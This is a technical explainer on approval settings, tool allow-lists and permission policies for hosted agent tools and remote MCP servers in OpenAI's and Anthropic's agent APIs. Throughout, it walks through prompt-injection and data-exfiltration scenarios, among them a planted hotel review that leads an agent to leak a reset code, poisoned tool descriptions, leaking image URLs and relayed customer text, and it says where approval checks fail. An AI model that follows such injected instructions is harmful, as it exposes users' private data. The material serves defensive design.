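# Approval requirements and domain restrictions on hosted agent tools and remote connectors

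## What hosted tools are and what their settings control

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to search the web, read a file or send a message. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an engineering account of OpenAI's own system, stresses that the model can only propose a call, not execute it.

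Developers often run their agents' tools in their own software, but AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also run some tools on their own servers during a request. These hosted tools include web search, web fetch (which retrieves the full text of a given page), containers for running code, and connections to outside services such as mail or payment systems. Because a hosted call never passes through the developer's code, the developer controls it through settings, either in the API request or in the provider's web dashboard.

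### Developer-run functions and hosted tools

The older arrangement is the developer-run function. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes five steps: the application sends a request that lists the available tools; the model returns a call; the application executes code with the arguments from that call; the application sends a second request containing the output; and the model either answers or makes further calls. Nothing has happened in the outside world by the end of the second step, so the developer can program the application to handle the function's name and arguments in any way before executing the call. For example, it can compare a recipient's address with a list, ask a person, write a log entry, or refuse and return an error message. None of this requires a special feature from the provider.

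A hosted tool runs on the provider's servers, so the application does not handle each call before it runs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls these tools "server-executed" and explains that the application usually only has to enable the tool and read the final answer. One request may trigger several searches or code runs before the application receives a response.

The following request to the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for building agents, offers the model one tool of each type:

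```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "input": "Is it raining in Lyon, and what is in the local news?",
  "tools": [
    {
      "type": "function",
      "name": "get_weather",
      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "city": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["city"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    { "type": "web_search" }
  ]
}
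```

If the model calls `get_weather`, the response contains the call and its arguments, and the lookup happens only if the application performs it. OpenAI runs `web_search` calls itself and returns text that already draws on the results, so the developer can't influence the search after sending the request. The developer must set any firm limit in the `web_search` entry, such as a list of permitted domains, or in the account settings. The developer can also write "search only official sites" in the prompt, but the model may not follow it.

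Anthropic's API does sometimes return control to the application mid-response. When the server-side loop reaches its iteration limit, the API returns an unfinished response for the application to resubmit. It also returns control when the model calls a hosted tool and a developer-run tool in the same parallel group, and Anthropic then runs the hosted call only after the application sends back its own results. An application could abandon the conversation at either point, but neither pause occurs on every call, so neither can serve as a general check.

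Providers present bypassing the developer's backend as an advantage, and it is faster. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* describes the round trip from the model through the backend to an outside service as a source of latency and extra work. But bypassing the backend also removes the place where a developer would have put a check.

### The main types of hosted tool

**Remote MCP servers.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, and a remote MCP server is an outside server that offers tools through it. The developer puts the server's address in the request. OpenAI then fetches the server's list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments, and adds it to the model's context (the text the model reads before responding). If the model calls a tool, OpenAI sends the arguments to the server and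 adds the result to the context. OpenAI's *MCP servers* guide warns that OpenAI has not verified these servers, that a malicious one can steal sensitive data from anything that enters the context, and that a server may change how its tools behave without notice. The developer therefore has to trust the server's operator as well as OpenAI. OpenAI recommends servers hosted by the company that provides the service, such as Stripe's server for Stripe payments, over those hosted by intermediaries.

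A **connector** is a ready-made link from the provider's service to a particular application. OpenAI offers connectors for Dropbox, Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, Outlook Calendar, Outlook Email and SharePoint. A request specifies a connector in almost the same way as a remote MCP server, but with a connector identifier instead of a server address. The developer's application must also supply an OAuth token, which grants limited access to a user's account. The token's scopes determine which of the connector's tools the model can use. OpenAI has deprecated connectors for models released after September 1, 2026, but existing models keep them.

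Hosted web tools include web search, which takes a query and returns results, and web fetch, which takes an address and returns the page. Both also send data out. A search sends its query to a search service, and a fetch sends a request to the server at the address, including any text that someone has put into the address. Both tools also bring in text that strangers wrote. Developers may still think of them as harmless because using them looks like reading.

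A **hosted container** is an isolated computing environment on the provider's servers where the model runs code or shell commands. OpenAI's earlier Code Interpreter runs only Python. Its newer shell tool, as Xu and colleagues describe it, can also run Go or Java programs, start a web server, and use standard command-line utilities, including `curl`, which sends requests over the network. The damage this code could do outside the container depends on its outbound network access, meaning its ability to open connections to other computers. OpenAI routes that traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that enforces allow lists of permitted destinations.

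Most of these services are recent. OpenAI released the Responses API with web search in March 2025. Its *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) announced support for remote MCP servers and Code Interpreter on May 21. Anthropic has also added code execution and MCP connections to its API, and its *Release Notes* date the beta of its web fetch tool to September 10, 2025. Xu and colleagues published their account of the shell tool and its containers on March 11, 2026.

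In 2026 both companies also opened managed agent services, in which the provider runs the whole agent loop rather than only single model requests. Tarre (2026) reported the first on April 11 in *Anthropic launches Claude Managed Agents in public beta*. OpenAI followed on September 10 with a public beta of its Agents API, which runs on the same software as its coding agent, Codex, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026). Developers still choose the tools and can supply their own functions, but OpenAI handles sessions, orchestration and error recovery.

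### Prompt injection and data exfiltration

The main danger these settings address is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a web page, file or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user. This can happen because the model receives everything in its context as one sequence of text, whether the user typed it or a web page supplied it, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. The user is the victim of a prompt injection, and Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk the model into misbehaving.

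An attacker's usual aim is data exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together make it easy to steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. A single tool can supply all three capabilities. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that an attacker might have written, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

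For example, an agent might be able to search and send a user's mail through a remote MCP server, fetch web pages, and run commands in a hosted container. The user asks it to find a hotel booking in the mail and check the hotel's cancellation terms online. An attacker has planted a guest review on the hotel's page, with a paragraph telling assistants that read it to find the user's latest password reset message and send its code to the attacker's site.

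| What the agent does | Control that could act there |
|---|---|
| Searches the mail for the booking | Approval of the mail call |
| Fetches the hotel's page, which brings the planted text into the context | Domain list on the fetch tool |
| Searches the mail again, now for the reset message | Approval of the mail call |
| Sends the code out by fetching an attacker's address with the code inside it | Domain list on the fetch tool |
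| Or sends it out by forwarding the message | Approval of the mail call |
| Or sends it out with a network command in the container | Network rule on the container |

Each control covers only some of the rows. Approval gives the application a chance to refuse the second mail search, but the reviewer sees two searches of the same mailbox within a minute and has to notice that the second has nothing to do with hotels. A domain list can block the fetch to the attacker's address, but it can't keep out the planted review, because the task requires the hotel's site to be on the list. The network rule matters only once the agent uses the container, where neither of the other controls, as placed here, would cover the traffic.

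An attacker may also use email instead of a web page, which leaves no hostile page for a domain list to block. Willison points out that anyone can email an agent that reads mail, and gives the example of a message asking the assistant to forward password reset emails and then delete them from the inbox.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave is therefore often more dependable than trying to detect malicious text as it arrives. Willison reports that vendors fixed almost all of the cases on his list, usually by closing the route through which data escaped. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an attack until it gets through. In a later post, he argues that the only solution is to remove one of the three capabilities, and he welcomes Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. OpenAI acknowledges in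 its description of the mode that injected text can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and distort its answers, so limiting outbound requests protects the user's secrets without making the agent's work more accurate.

### Who sets a control, and what a default does

Four parties can influence the same tool call. One is the provider, which builds some limits into the tool itself. For example, since October 7, 2026, the fetch tool in Anthropic's managed service has opened only addresses that have already appeared in the session. This rule applies without any developer setting.

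An organization administrator can set limits for everyone on the company's account. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, since October 20, 2026, administrators have been able to turn off web fetch from the dashboard. When it is off, an ordinary API request that includes the tool fails with an error. Administrators can also leave the tool on and restrict its domains. In the managed service, a page must then pass both the organization's list and the developer's, so a developer can only narrow what the administrator permits.

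The developer makes most of the decisions, including which tools to offer, which domains to allow, and which calls must wait for approval. End users can withhold access to an account or grant a narrower scope, but they see an approval request only if the developer's application shows it to them. In the Responses API, the approval request goes to the application, which replies with the request's identifier and a yes or no, and can do so without consulting anyone.

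Much depends on the default, the behavior that applies when the developer leaves a setting out. A default is convenient if enabling the tool, with no other settings, lets calls run immediately or lets the tool reach any address. The agent then works on the first try, but a developer who never considered the risk has accepted it. With a cautious default, calls wait for approval, or the tool can't reach any address until someone allows it. A developer who overlooks the setting then gets an agent that stalls, which is annoying but easy to notice.

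The Responses API has both cautious and convenient defaults. If a request lists a remote MCP server without the `require_approval` setting, the API asks for approval before sending any data to that server. The bare `web_search` entry in the request above runs immediately and has no domain list.

This test has limits. Developers copy sample code, and the quickstart request in OpenAI's MCP guide turns approvals off, so a cautious default may protect fewer applications than its wording suggests. An empty setting can also behave very differently from an absent one. In Anthropic's managed service, the web tools return no pages or search results in an environment with limited networking and an empty host allow list. Defaults also change. Before October 7, 2026, this host list did not apply to the web tools.

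## Approval requests for remote MCP servers in the OpenAI Responses API

In the Responses API, a setting called `require_approval` decides which calls to a remote MCP server wait for the developer's application and which run at once. The developer writes it into the server's entry in the request. If the entry has no such setting, every call waits. OpenAI recommends in its guide, as of October 18, 2026, that developers review all the data they share with a remote server, and the default gives them the chance to do so before each call. (OpenAI's Agents API configures its MCP connections separately.)

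In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop's support agent that the shop charged her twice for one order. The agent can reach the shop's payment service through a remote MCP server, whose tools include `find_customer`, `list_payments`, `get_payment`, `list_refunds` and `create_refund`. It makes five read calls to find the customer, list her payments, open the two suspicious ones, and check for earlier refunds. Then it calls `create_refund` for 45 euros.

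### One call from start to finish

The API first fetches the server's list of tools and returns it to the application as an `mcp_list_tools` item. The API does not fetch the list again while that item stays in the conversation, so OpenAI recommends keeping it there to save time.

When the model proposes the refund, the API holds the call back and returns an item like this:

```json
{
  "id": "mcpr_4821",
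  "type": "mcp_approval_request",
  "server_label": "payments",
  "name": "create_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"payment_id\": \"pay_7731\", \"amount\": 4500, \"currency\": \"eur\"}"
}
```

The fields match those in OpenAI's sample of September 26, 2026. None of them contains the model's reason for requesting the refund. To show a reviewer the customer's name or the two charges, the application has to take them from earlier items in the conversation or from the shop's own database.

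The application answers by sending a new request:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "previous_response_id": "resp_1907",
  "tools": [
    {
      "type": "mcp",
      "server_label": "payments",
      "server_url": "https://mcp.payments.example",
      "authorization": "$PAYMENTS_TOKEN",
      "require_approval": "always"
    }
  ],
  "input": [
    {
      "type": "mcp_approval_response",
      "approval_request_id": "mcpr_4821",
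      "approve": true
    }
  ]
}
```

If `approve` is true, the API runs the call and records its arguments and result in an `mcp_call` item. If it is false, the call does not run, but the model may still answer without the refund or propose something else. An approval applies to a single call, so if the model splits the refund into two calls, the application receives two approval requests.

The application's reply to an approval request includes the server's entry again, with its access token. OpenAI does not store the `authorization` value, so the application must send it with every request. If a manager doesn't approve a call until the next morning, the application needs a token that is valid then.

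The answer must also be linked to the response that contained the approval request, which `previous_response_id` does here. A developer can instead pass the earlier output items back as input, which gives more control over what stays in the context. OpenAI's Conversations API is another option and keeps the history on OpenAI's servers, but some developers have had trouble combining it with approvals. In the forum thread *Incorrect behavior of Conversation API with MCP Approval output item*, one participant blames that API for the errors and suggests trying `previous_response_id`.

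### What approval does not cover

OpenAI's promise to ask before sharing any data cannot cover the request for the tool list, because the API sends that request before it asks for approval. The server's operator can see that someone has connected, and if the server requires a token to list its tools, the API has to send one. The API does not send the contents of the conversation until the application approves a call.

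The tool descriptions that come with the list are a bigger problem, because the server's operator writes them and the model reads them before anyone has approved anything. OpenAI warns that a malicious server may include hidden instructions. It mentions safeguards that help detect and block them but doesn't give a success rate.

Suppose the shop's agent also uses a parcel-tracking server, and the description of its tracking tool includes an instruction to copy the customer's payment history into a `notes` argument. If tracking calls need approval, the history appears in the approval request, where a reviewer can catch it. But if the instruction is instead to open a URL containing the history, no approval request appears, because `require_approval` applies only to MCP calls.

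The `defer_loading` setting, which OpenAI offers to save tokens, reduces this exposure somewhat. The model starts with only the server's label and the developer's description of the server, and the individual tool definitions load when the model needs them. This keeps the definitions out of conversations that never use the server, but in other conversations they still reach the model before any approval.

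Approval also doesn't cover what the server sends back. When the application approves a `get_payment` call, it approves only the arguments being sent. The API puts the result straight into the context, and the application sees it only afterwards, in the `mcp_call` item. A payment record might include a note the customer typed at checkout, telling any assistant to refund all of her orders. A reviewer can't catch the note when approving the `get_payment` call, but can still refuse any refund calls that follow.

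Private data can leak even after the last tool call. OpenAI warns developers against requesting URLs that appear in tool results or embedding images from them. If the shop's help-desk page displays the agent's answer with an image from an attacker's site, the employee's browser requests that image, which can send the attacker private data contained in the URL. Loading the image isn't a tool call, so it doesn't trigger an approval request, and the application has to check or remove such links itself.

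A developer who wants to inspect results before the model reads them can call the server from their own application instead of using the hosted tool. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide to the JavaScript version of its Agents SDK (a library for building agents), describes how an application can connect to a public remote server and make the calls itself. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends connecting from the developer's own software when that software should control connections, filtering or approvals. This brings back the round trip through the backend and the delay that hosted calls avoid, but it lets the developer check both the arguments and the results.

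### Approval policies and tool lists

`require_approval` accepts `"always"`, `"never"`, or an object that sets the policy for particular tools. In OpenAI's example of the object form, the tools listed under `never` run without approval, while the server's other tools still require it.

`allowed_tools` takes effect before the approval step. The API imports only the tools on that list, so the model does not receive the descriptions of the others and cannot call them. OpenAI presents it mainly as a way to reduce cost and delay with servers that offer dozens of tools, but it is also a firmer security control than approval, which fails if a tired reviewer approves a bad refund.

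The shop could use both settings:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp",
  "server_label": "payments",
  "server_url": "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "authorization": "$PAYMENTS_TOKEN",
  "allowed_tools": [
    "find_customer",
    "list_payments",
    "get_payment",
    "list_refunds",
    "create_refund"
  ],
  "require_approval": {
    "never": {
      "tool_names": [
        "find_customer",
        "list_payments",
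        "get_payment",
        "list_refunds"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The model gets five tools. Four run immediately, and `create_refund` runs only after approval. If the payment server also has a tool for canceling subscriptions, the model can't use it because it isn't one of the five.

The double-charge case then works out as follows, if the model proposes one call at a time:

| `require_approval` | Pauses | Requests the application sends |
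|---|---|---|
| `"always"` | 6 | 7 |
| Four read tools listed under `never` | 1 | 2 |
| `"never"` | 0 | 1 |

If the model proposes several calls in one response, the application may need fewer API requests, but each call that requires approval still needs its own answer.

With `"never"`, the refund has already gone through by the time the application receives the response. A reviewer under `"always"` has to approve five lookups before reaching the refund, and may be approving out of habit by then. Exempting the read tools from approval is the best of the three choices here, provided that the payment company runs the server.

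That condition matters because a read call also sends data. The payment company learns very little from a request for one of its own payment records, but the model can put anything into a search query sent to an unfamiliar server. OpenAI's sample exempts from approval two tools on DeepWiki, a server that answers questions about software projects, including `ask_question`. This is harmless for a public question about a protocol. But if an agent with customer records in its context used the same configuration, an injected instruction could make it include those records in a question, which would be sent without an approval request.

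The sample in the JavaScript guide is more careful in that it requires approval for `fetch_generic_url_content`, which, judging by its name, can open any URL. It exempts two tools that search and read one project's code and documentation.

The API's filters can also select tools by `readOnlyHint`, an MCP annotation that marks a tool as read-only, instead of by name. The server's operator supplies the annotation, and a dishonest operator can attach it to a tool that changes data. A filter that exempts every tool marked read-only from approval is therefore safe only with a server the developer already trusts. Many servers may not supply the annotation. In the tool list that OpenAI published in September for a dice-rolling server, the annotations field was null.

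### The empty exemption list

In the forum post *Response API*, a developer reported a serious fault in the per-tool filter. The developer's program computed the list of exempt tools and placed it under `never`. When the list was empty, the API stopped sending approval requests altogether. The developer had expected approval requests for every tool, since an empty list should exempt none.

The developer also saw odd results when combining `never` with `always`, but says they did not test that further. The post is a single report that includes the configuration but no logged responses. Still, its first claim is specific and plausible. One guess is that the API reads a filter with no names as a filter without conditions, so `never` matches every tool.

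OpenAI had not replied in the thread by March 12, 2026, and there appears to be no public record of a fix. OpenAI's guide of October 18 does not explain how the API treats an empty list. A developer can test this by sending a harmless call with an empty list and checking whether the response contains an approval request.

The fault, if it persists, would appear at a bad moment. An exemption list becomes empty when someone removes the last tool from it, probably because they want tighter control. The application would keep working, faster than before, and nothing would suggest that approvals had stopped. The developer's workaround, written here in Python, is to switch to `"always"` whenever the list is empty:

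```python
exempt = load_exempt_tools()

if exempt:
    policy = {"never": {"tool_names": exempt}}
else:
    policy = "always"
```

This costs nothing even if OpenAI has since corrected the behavior, because both forms should then mean the same thing.

### Who answers the request

The API cannot detect whether a person read the arguments, a program checked them against a rule, or code automatically approved every request. Whether a person reviews a request therefore depends on how the developer built the application.

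OpenAI's SDKs let either a person or a program answer approval requests. In the JavaScript version, the run can stop and give the application a list of interruptions. The guide's sample code prints each tool's name and arguments in a terminal and waits for someone to type "y". Alternatively, the developer can supply a function called `onApproval` that answers automatically, which OpenAI suggests for cases where a program can tell whether a call is safe.

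The Python version has a similar function, `on_approval_request`. In OpenAI's example, it approves a call if the tool's name is on a short list of safe tools, and otherwise refuses with the reason "Escalate to a human reviewer". The refused call doesn't run, and because the reason is only a string, nobody is notified unless the developer writes code to do that.

Answering approval requests automatically can be a good use of the mechanism, because it lets a developer run the checks that could have preceded an ordinary function call. These checks can examine the arguments, which `require_approval` alone cannot. For the refund, a program can look up `pay_7731` and confirm that it belongs to the customer who wrote in, that the amount does not exceed the original payment, and that the shop has not already refunded it. A program will do this more reliably than an employee who sees only a payment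 number. It could pass refunds over 100 euros to an employee, who can better judge whether the customer's explanation makes sense.

An application provides little protection if it answers approval requests with a function that always returns true, perhaps because a developer wanted to avoid pauses during testing. The request still sets `require_approval` to `"always"`, so someone who reviews only the configuration would conclude that the application checks every call. The reviewer has to read the code that answers the approval requests to know how much protection the setting gives.

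Each approval covers one call, so the API has no built-in way for a user to approve a tool for a whole session. A developer can add this by having the application remember the user's choice and answer later approval requests itself, or by adding the tool to the `never` list in the next API request. Either way, the user approves future arguments without seeing them. That may be fine for `list_refunds`, but it would be a poor choice for `create_refund`.

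### Servers that change their tools

When `allowed_tools` and the per-tool filters use names, they identify a tool only by its name. But the operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without renaming it. For example, a developer might exempt `get_payment` from approval when it accepts only a payment number. The operator later adds an optional `context` argument and asks, in the description, for a summary of the conversation. The exemption still applies, so the summaries go to the server without an approval request.

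New tools are less of a problem. If the operator adds `delete_customer`, an `allowed_tools` list of names keeps it away from the model. Without that list, the API imports the tool, but a call to it should still wait for approval under `"always"` or a `never` list that omits it. Under `"never"`, the call can run without approval.

A developer can detect changed tool definitions by saving the tools listed in the `mcp_list_tools` item and comparing them with the list in each new conversation. However, the API can fetch the list and run calls exempt from approval within a single request, so the model may already have used a changed definition by the time the application sees it.

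One way around this is to start each conversation with `"always"`. The first proposed call then waits for approval, and the response also contains the tool list. If the list matches the saved copy, the application approves the call and can use the per-tool filter from then on. Keeping the list in the context also prevents the API from fetching a new one mid-conversation. Starting with `"always"` would add one pause to each of the shop's conversations.

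Comparing definitions can't reveal a change in the server's code, because the operator can start copying the arguments elsewhere without altering the description. The main protection is OpenAI's advice to prefer servers run by the service providers themselves. OpenAI concedes that few official servers exist and that developers may be tempted by "aggregators", its term for organizations that pass requests to a service they do not operate. OpenAI asks developers who must use one to take extra care and look closely at how it uses the data. In the shop's case, an aggregator would see every refund and every payment record the agent opens.

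OpenAI also recommends logging all data sent to an MCP server and reviewing the logs periodically. OpenAI keeps a record of requests with `store` set to true for 30 days, unless the organization uses Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep customer content. Organizations with Zero Data Retention need their own log. In either case, a useful record would include the tool's name, its full arguments, the result, and who or what approved the call, though the API can't identify the approver.

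The server's operator also has its own storage policy. If a company has arranged for OpenAI to keep its data in Europe, that commitment doesn't cover data sent to the MCP server. The pause for approval is the company's last chance to stop a call that would send the data outside Europe.

### The default and the code developers copy

Sample code often overrides the API's default of requiring approval. OpenAI's September 26 quickstart connected to a dice-rolling server on a public hosting platform and set `require_approval` to `"never"`. By October 18, OpenAI had replaced the dice server with its own documentation server. The new sample still uses `"never"`, but OpenAI now explains that the sample skips approvals because the query is public, and tells developers to require approval when they share sensitive data.

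That explanation improves the guide but does not fit its other examples. The October guide's example for reading a user's Google Calendar also uses `"never"`, as did the September version's Dropbox example, and both involve private data. The September Stripe example, which creates a 20-dollar payment link, omits the setting, so the API requires approval first. A developer who copied the calendar example's setting into a payment request would lose that approval step.

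Other companies' samples vary. Microsoft's *model context protocol* explicitly sets the approval policy to `"always"` when connecting to GitHub's MCP server, so anyone reading the code can see it.

OpenAI's documentation for the JavaScript Agents SDK lists `"never"` as the default for `requireApproval`, whereas the API requires approval for every call by default. A developer who has read the API guide might leave out the option, expecting every call to wait for approval, but if the SDK behaves as documented, the calls will run without it.

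Paired samples in OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* support the same conclusion. They attach the same server in JavaScript and Python. The JavaScript sample has no approval setting, while the Python sample contains `"require_approval": "never"`. The two samples do the same thing only if the JavaScript library defaults to `"never"`.

The Python SDK takes the server's entry in the API's own format, inside the `tool_config` argument. If the developer leaves out the approval setting, the SDK presumably sends the entry without it, and the API applies `"always"`. The same omission would therefore probably have opposite effects in OpenAI's two SDKs.

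LangChain, an independent framework for building agents, has a JavaScript wrapper for the same OpenAI tool. The wrapper's documentation lists `"always"` as the default approval setting, but its samples for a dice server and for Google Calendar set `"never"`. If the developer omits the setting, the wrapper leaves it out of the request, so the API's own default applies.

| How the developer makes the request | Effect of leaving the approval setting out |
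|---|---|
| Direct request to the Responses API | Every MCP call waits |
| OpenAI's JavaScript Agents SDK | No MCP call waits, according to its documentation |
| OpenAI's Python Agents SDK | Every MCP call presumably waits |
| LangChain's JavaScript wrapper | Every MCP call waits |

Software that imitates the Responses API can also have a different approval default. At least one open-source schema for the same kind of request lists `"never"` as the default, so a team that moves its agent to another server could lose its approval requests without changing its own code.

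In the API, the object form groups tool names under each policy, as in the shop's configuration. The text of the OpenAI for JavaScript and OpenAI for Python guides instead describes it as a mapping from tool names to policies, although the sample code in the JavaScript guide matches the API. Developers should follow the structure of the samples rather than the description.

Stating the approval policy explicitly in every server entry avoids most of these differences. A developer can then test the policy by asking the agent to use a tool that requires approval and checking that the API returns an `mcp_approval_request`. The test is worth repeating after a library update, which may change what the library sends.

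### The older connectors

OpenAI's built-in connectors use the same approval settings, with the same default. The tools OpenAI lists for them search, list and fetch data. The Gmail connector, for example, can find and read messages but not send them, so it cannot forward a stolen message by itself. The main risk is that private material enters the context, where an injected instruction could make the model send it out through another tool. Strangers can also supply that instruction through the connector, for instance in an email or a calendar invitation. Setting a calendar connector to `"never"` lets such text in without a pause for approval, but a reviewer who saw only the search arguments could not have spotted it anyway.

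An access token can permit actions that the connector's tools don't offer. OpenAI lists the scope `gmail.modify` for every Gmail tool that searches or reads mail, but Google also lets applications with that scope send and change messages. If a Gmail token leaked from the developer's application, a thief could therefore do more with it than the model could through the tools. The Outlook connector, by contrast, needs only `Mail.Read`.

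OpenAI has deprecated connectors for models released after September 1, 2026, so its connector examples use GPT-5.2. For the newer models, OpenAI tells developers to connect to a remote MCP server by its address. If the server is private, they can use Secure MCP Tunnel, which links it to OpenAI without exposing it to the public internet.

Developers who make this change should reconsider their approval policy. OpenAI has not verified the remote servers that replace its connectors, and a mail provider's server may well offer tools for sending and deleting messages. A policy of `"never"` that used to cover only reading would then also cover sending and deleting. A `never` list of named tools is safer to carry over. If the new server uses different names, its tools will not match the list, and calls to them should require approval. If it uses the same names, the developer still has to check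 what those tools do.

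## Approval policies in managed agent services and other providers' APIs

In a managed agent service, the provider keeps the agent working between the application's messages, so the approval policy is set in the stored configuration of the agent or session instead of in each request. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents has a full set of approval policies. OpenAI's Agents API has no documented setting for approving MCP calls, so a developer who wants the agent to pause for approval before those calls has to build that step.

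### Permission policies in Claude Managed Agents

As of November 20, 2026, Anthropic's *Permission policies* guide describes three policies. Under `always_allow`, a tool runs as soon as the model calls it. Under `always_ask`, the session pauses until the application responds. Under `auto`, Anthropic's server evaluates each call, then runs it, denies it or pauses.

The policies cover the tools that Anthropic's service runs: a built-in toolset, which includes `bash` for shell commands, and the toolsets of remote MCP servers. They do not cover custom tools, which run in the developer's own application.

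Built-in toolsets default to `always_allow` and MCP toolsets to `always_ask`. Anthropic says the MCP default is meant to prevent tools newly added by a server's operator from running without approval. It also helps when an existing tool changes but keeps its name, because calls to that tool also wait for approval.

Anthropic doesn't explain the default for its built-in tools. One likely reason is that Anthropic writes these tools, so no outside operator can alter them. But `bash` can run almost any command, including one that deletes the agent's work, and two of Anthropic's samples set it to `always_ask`.

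A sample for a GitHub server sets the whole MCP toolset to `always_allow`. This gives up the protection that Anthropic has just described, because any tool the operator adds later will also run at once. Per-tool overrides avoid the problem. The online shop from the previous section could configure its agent like this:

```yaml
mcp_servers:
  - type: url
    name: payments
    url: https://mcp.payments.example
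tools:
  - type: agent_toolset_20260401
    configs:
      - name: bash
        permission_policy:
          type: always_ask
  - type: mcp_toolset
    mcp_server_name: payments
    configs:
      - name: find_customer
        permission_policy:
          type: always_allow
      - name: list_payments
        permission_policy:
          type: always_allow
      - name: get_payment
        permission_policy:
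          type: always_allow
      - name: list_refunds
        permission_policy:
          type: always_allow
```

The four lookups run immediately. `create_refund` isn't on the list, so it keeps the default and waits for approval, as would a `delete_customer` tool added next month. If the operator renamed `get_payment`, the override would no longer match and the renamed tool would also wait. But if `get_payment` changed and kept its name, it would still run without approval, as in the Responses API.

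A permission policy controls when an agent's tool runs. To remove the tool from the agent, the developer disables it instead. If the model calls a disabled tool, the server denies the call without checking any policy.

Anthropic applies a policy change only to sessions created afterward, so a running session keeps the policy it started with. If the shop discovers on Tuesday that `bash` should have needed approval, it has to stop Monday's sessions as well as correct the agent. It should also check whether its code starts new sessions with a particular version of the agent instead of the latest, which is possible according to Anthropic's *Create Session*. An old version would presumably keep the old policy.

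### The pause and the answer

When a call needs approval, the session emits an event that describes it. For the 45-euro refund, the main fields would be:

```json
{
  "type": "agent.mcp_tool_use",
  "id": "sevt_4821",
  "name": "create_refund",
  "input": {
    "payment_id": "pay_7731",
    "amount": 4500,
    "currency": "eur"
  },
  "evaluated_permission": "ask",
  "evaluation": { "type": "always_ask" }
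}
```

The session then goes idle. A second event, `session.status_idle`, gives `requires_action` as the reason for stopping and lists the IDs of the calls that are holding it up. The application answers each one:

```json
{
  "type": "user.tool_confirmation",
  "tool_use_id": "sevt_4821",
  "result": "deny",
  "deny_message": "The shop refunded this payment by hand this morning."
}
```

The agent receives the `deny_message` with the refusal, so a reviewer can redirect the work as well as stop it. In Anthropic's example, the reviewer uses the message to tell the agent to create issues in a staging project instead of the production one. With the message above, the shop's agent could tell the customer that her money is on its way.

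The session resumes only after the application has answered every blocking call. If the agent proposes two refunds together and a manager approves one, that refund still waits until someone decides on the other. The application can send several answers in one request.

An ordinary session waits indefinitely for an answer, which suits approvals that take a night or a weekend. Unlike in the Responses API, the application does not have to resend the tool configuration with its answer. But an unanswered request never expires, so an employee who approves the refund on Thursday is approving the arguments from Monday, and somebody may have refunded the customer in between. The shop's code should check the payment again before sending the approval. It can also subscribe to webhooks (messages that Anthropic sends to the application's server) to learn that a session has paused.

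Workflow runs are an exception because several threads can work at once. While a call from one thread waits for approval, others may continue, so the session can stay active and never send the idle event. An application that watches only for that event would miss the request, so Anthropic tells developers to respond to the tool-use event itself. A waiting call lapses when the run finishes with its thread or the run ends.

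Every tool-use event records the outcome of the permission check, and most also record the policy that produced it. An auditor can therefore see whether a refund ran because the policy allowed it outright or because the server evaluated it as safe, which a bare list of calls would not show. The auditor still needs the shop's own log to find out which employee approved a refund.

### The `auto` policy

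No toolset uses `auto` by default, but the developer can turn it on for a whole toolset or a single tool. The server then evaluates each call based on the tool, the call's input, the agent's earlier calls, and what the user has asked for. Unlike `always_allow` and `always_ask`, `auto` may treat two calls to the same tool differently.

| Server's determination | Result | Reason code in the event |
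|---|---|---|
| The call is safe | The tool runs | None |
| The call is high-risk | The tool does not run, and the agent receives an error | `high_risk` |
| No determination | The session pauses for the application's answer | `indeterminate` |

If the shop put `create_refund` under `auto`, the server might run a refund that matches the customer's complaint, pause on one for a different amount than she mentioned, and deny one that covers her entire order history. These are guesses about a decision process that the developer cannot inspect. Anthropic publishes the three outcomes and their codes in the guide, but no error rate.

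The pause works as it does under `always_ask`, but the client cannot reverse a denial. By the time the application sees the denial event, the server has already given the agent an error in place of a result, and the session has continued. No call is pending, so the API rejects any confirmation the application sends for that event with a 400 error.

Anthropic does not explain why it built denials this way. One effect is that an application whose code approves everything, through carelessness or because an attacker has altered it, cannot approve a call that the server classified as high-risk. The drawback is that a developer also cannot approve a legitimate call that the server has misclassified.

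The server's denial is final for that call, but the developer keeps control of the tool. A new user message that clearly asks for the action can lead the server to allow a call it would otherwise deny, though Anthropic treats some calls as high-risk no matter who asks. The developer can also set the tool to `always_ask` for later sessions, which returns the decision to the application, or offer the same action as a custom tool.

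In the double-charge case, `auto` would reduce the number of pauses only if the server classified the refund as safe. For the four lookups, `auto` has little advantage over `always_allow`, provided the shop trusts the payment company. `auto` makes more sense for a tool like `bash`, whose calls range from listing a folder to deleting it. A fixed policy would either interrupt the agent for a listing or let a deletion through.

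### When an end user's text counts as intent

Under `auto`, the server takes the user's intent from `user.message` events, which the application posts to the session. It does not take intent from tool results, fetched web pages, MCP server responses or messages between threads. The planted hotel review from the earlier example can still mislead the model into proposing a search for password reset emails. But the server does not count the review as a request from the user, so it has no basis for treating the search as something the user wanted.

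This protection depends on who writes the user messages. In an internal tool, an employee types them, but in the shop's support chat, the application passes on what a customer types. Anthropic warns that the server treats such relayed text as the developer's intent, and that the text can get a call allowed. A customer could write that she manages the shop and wants all of her orders refunded as a test, and the server would have only the application's message to judge by.

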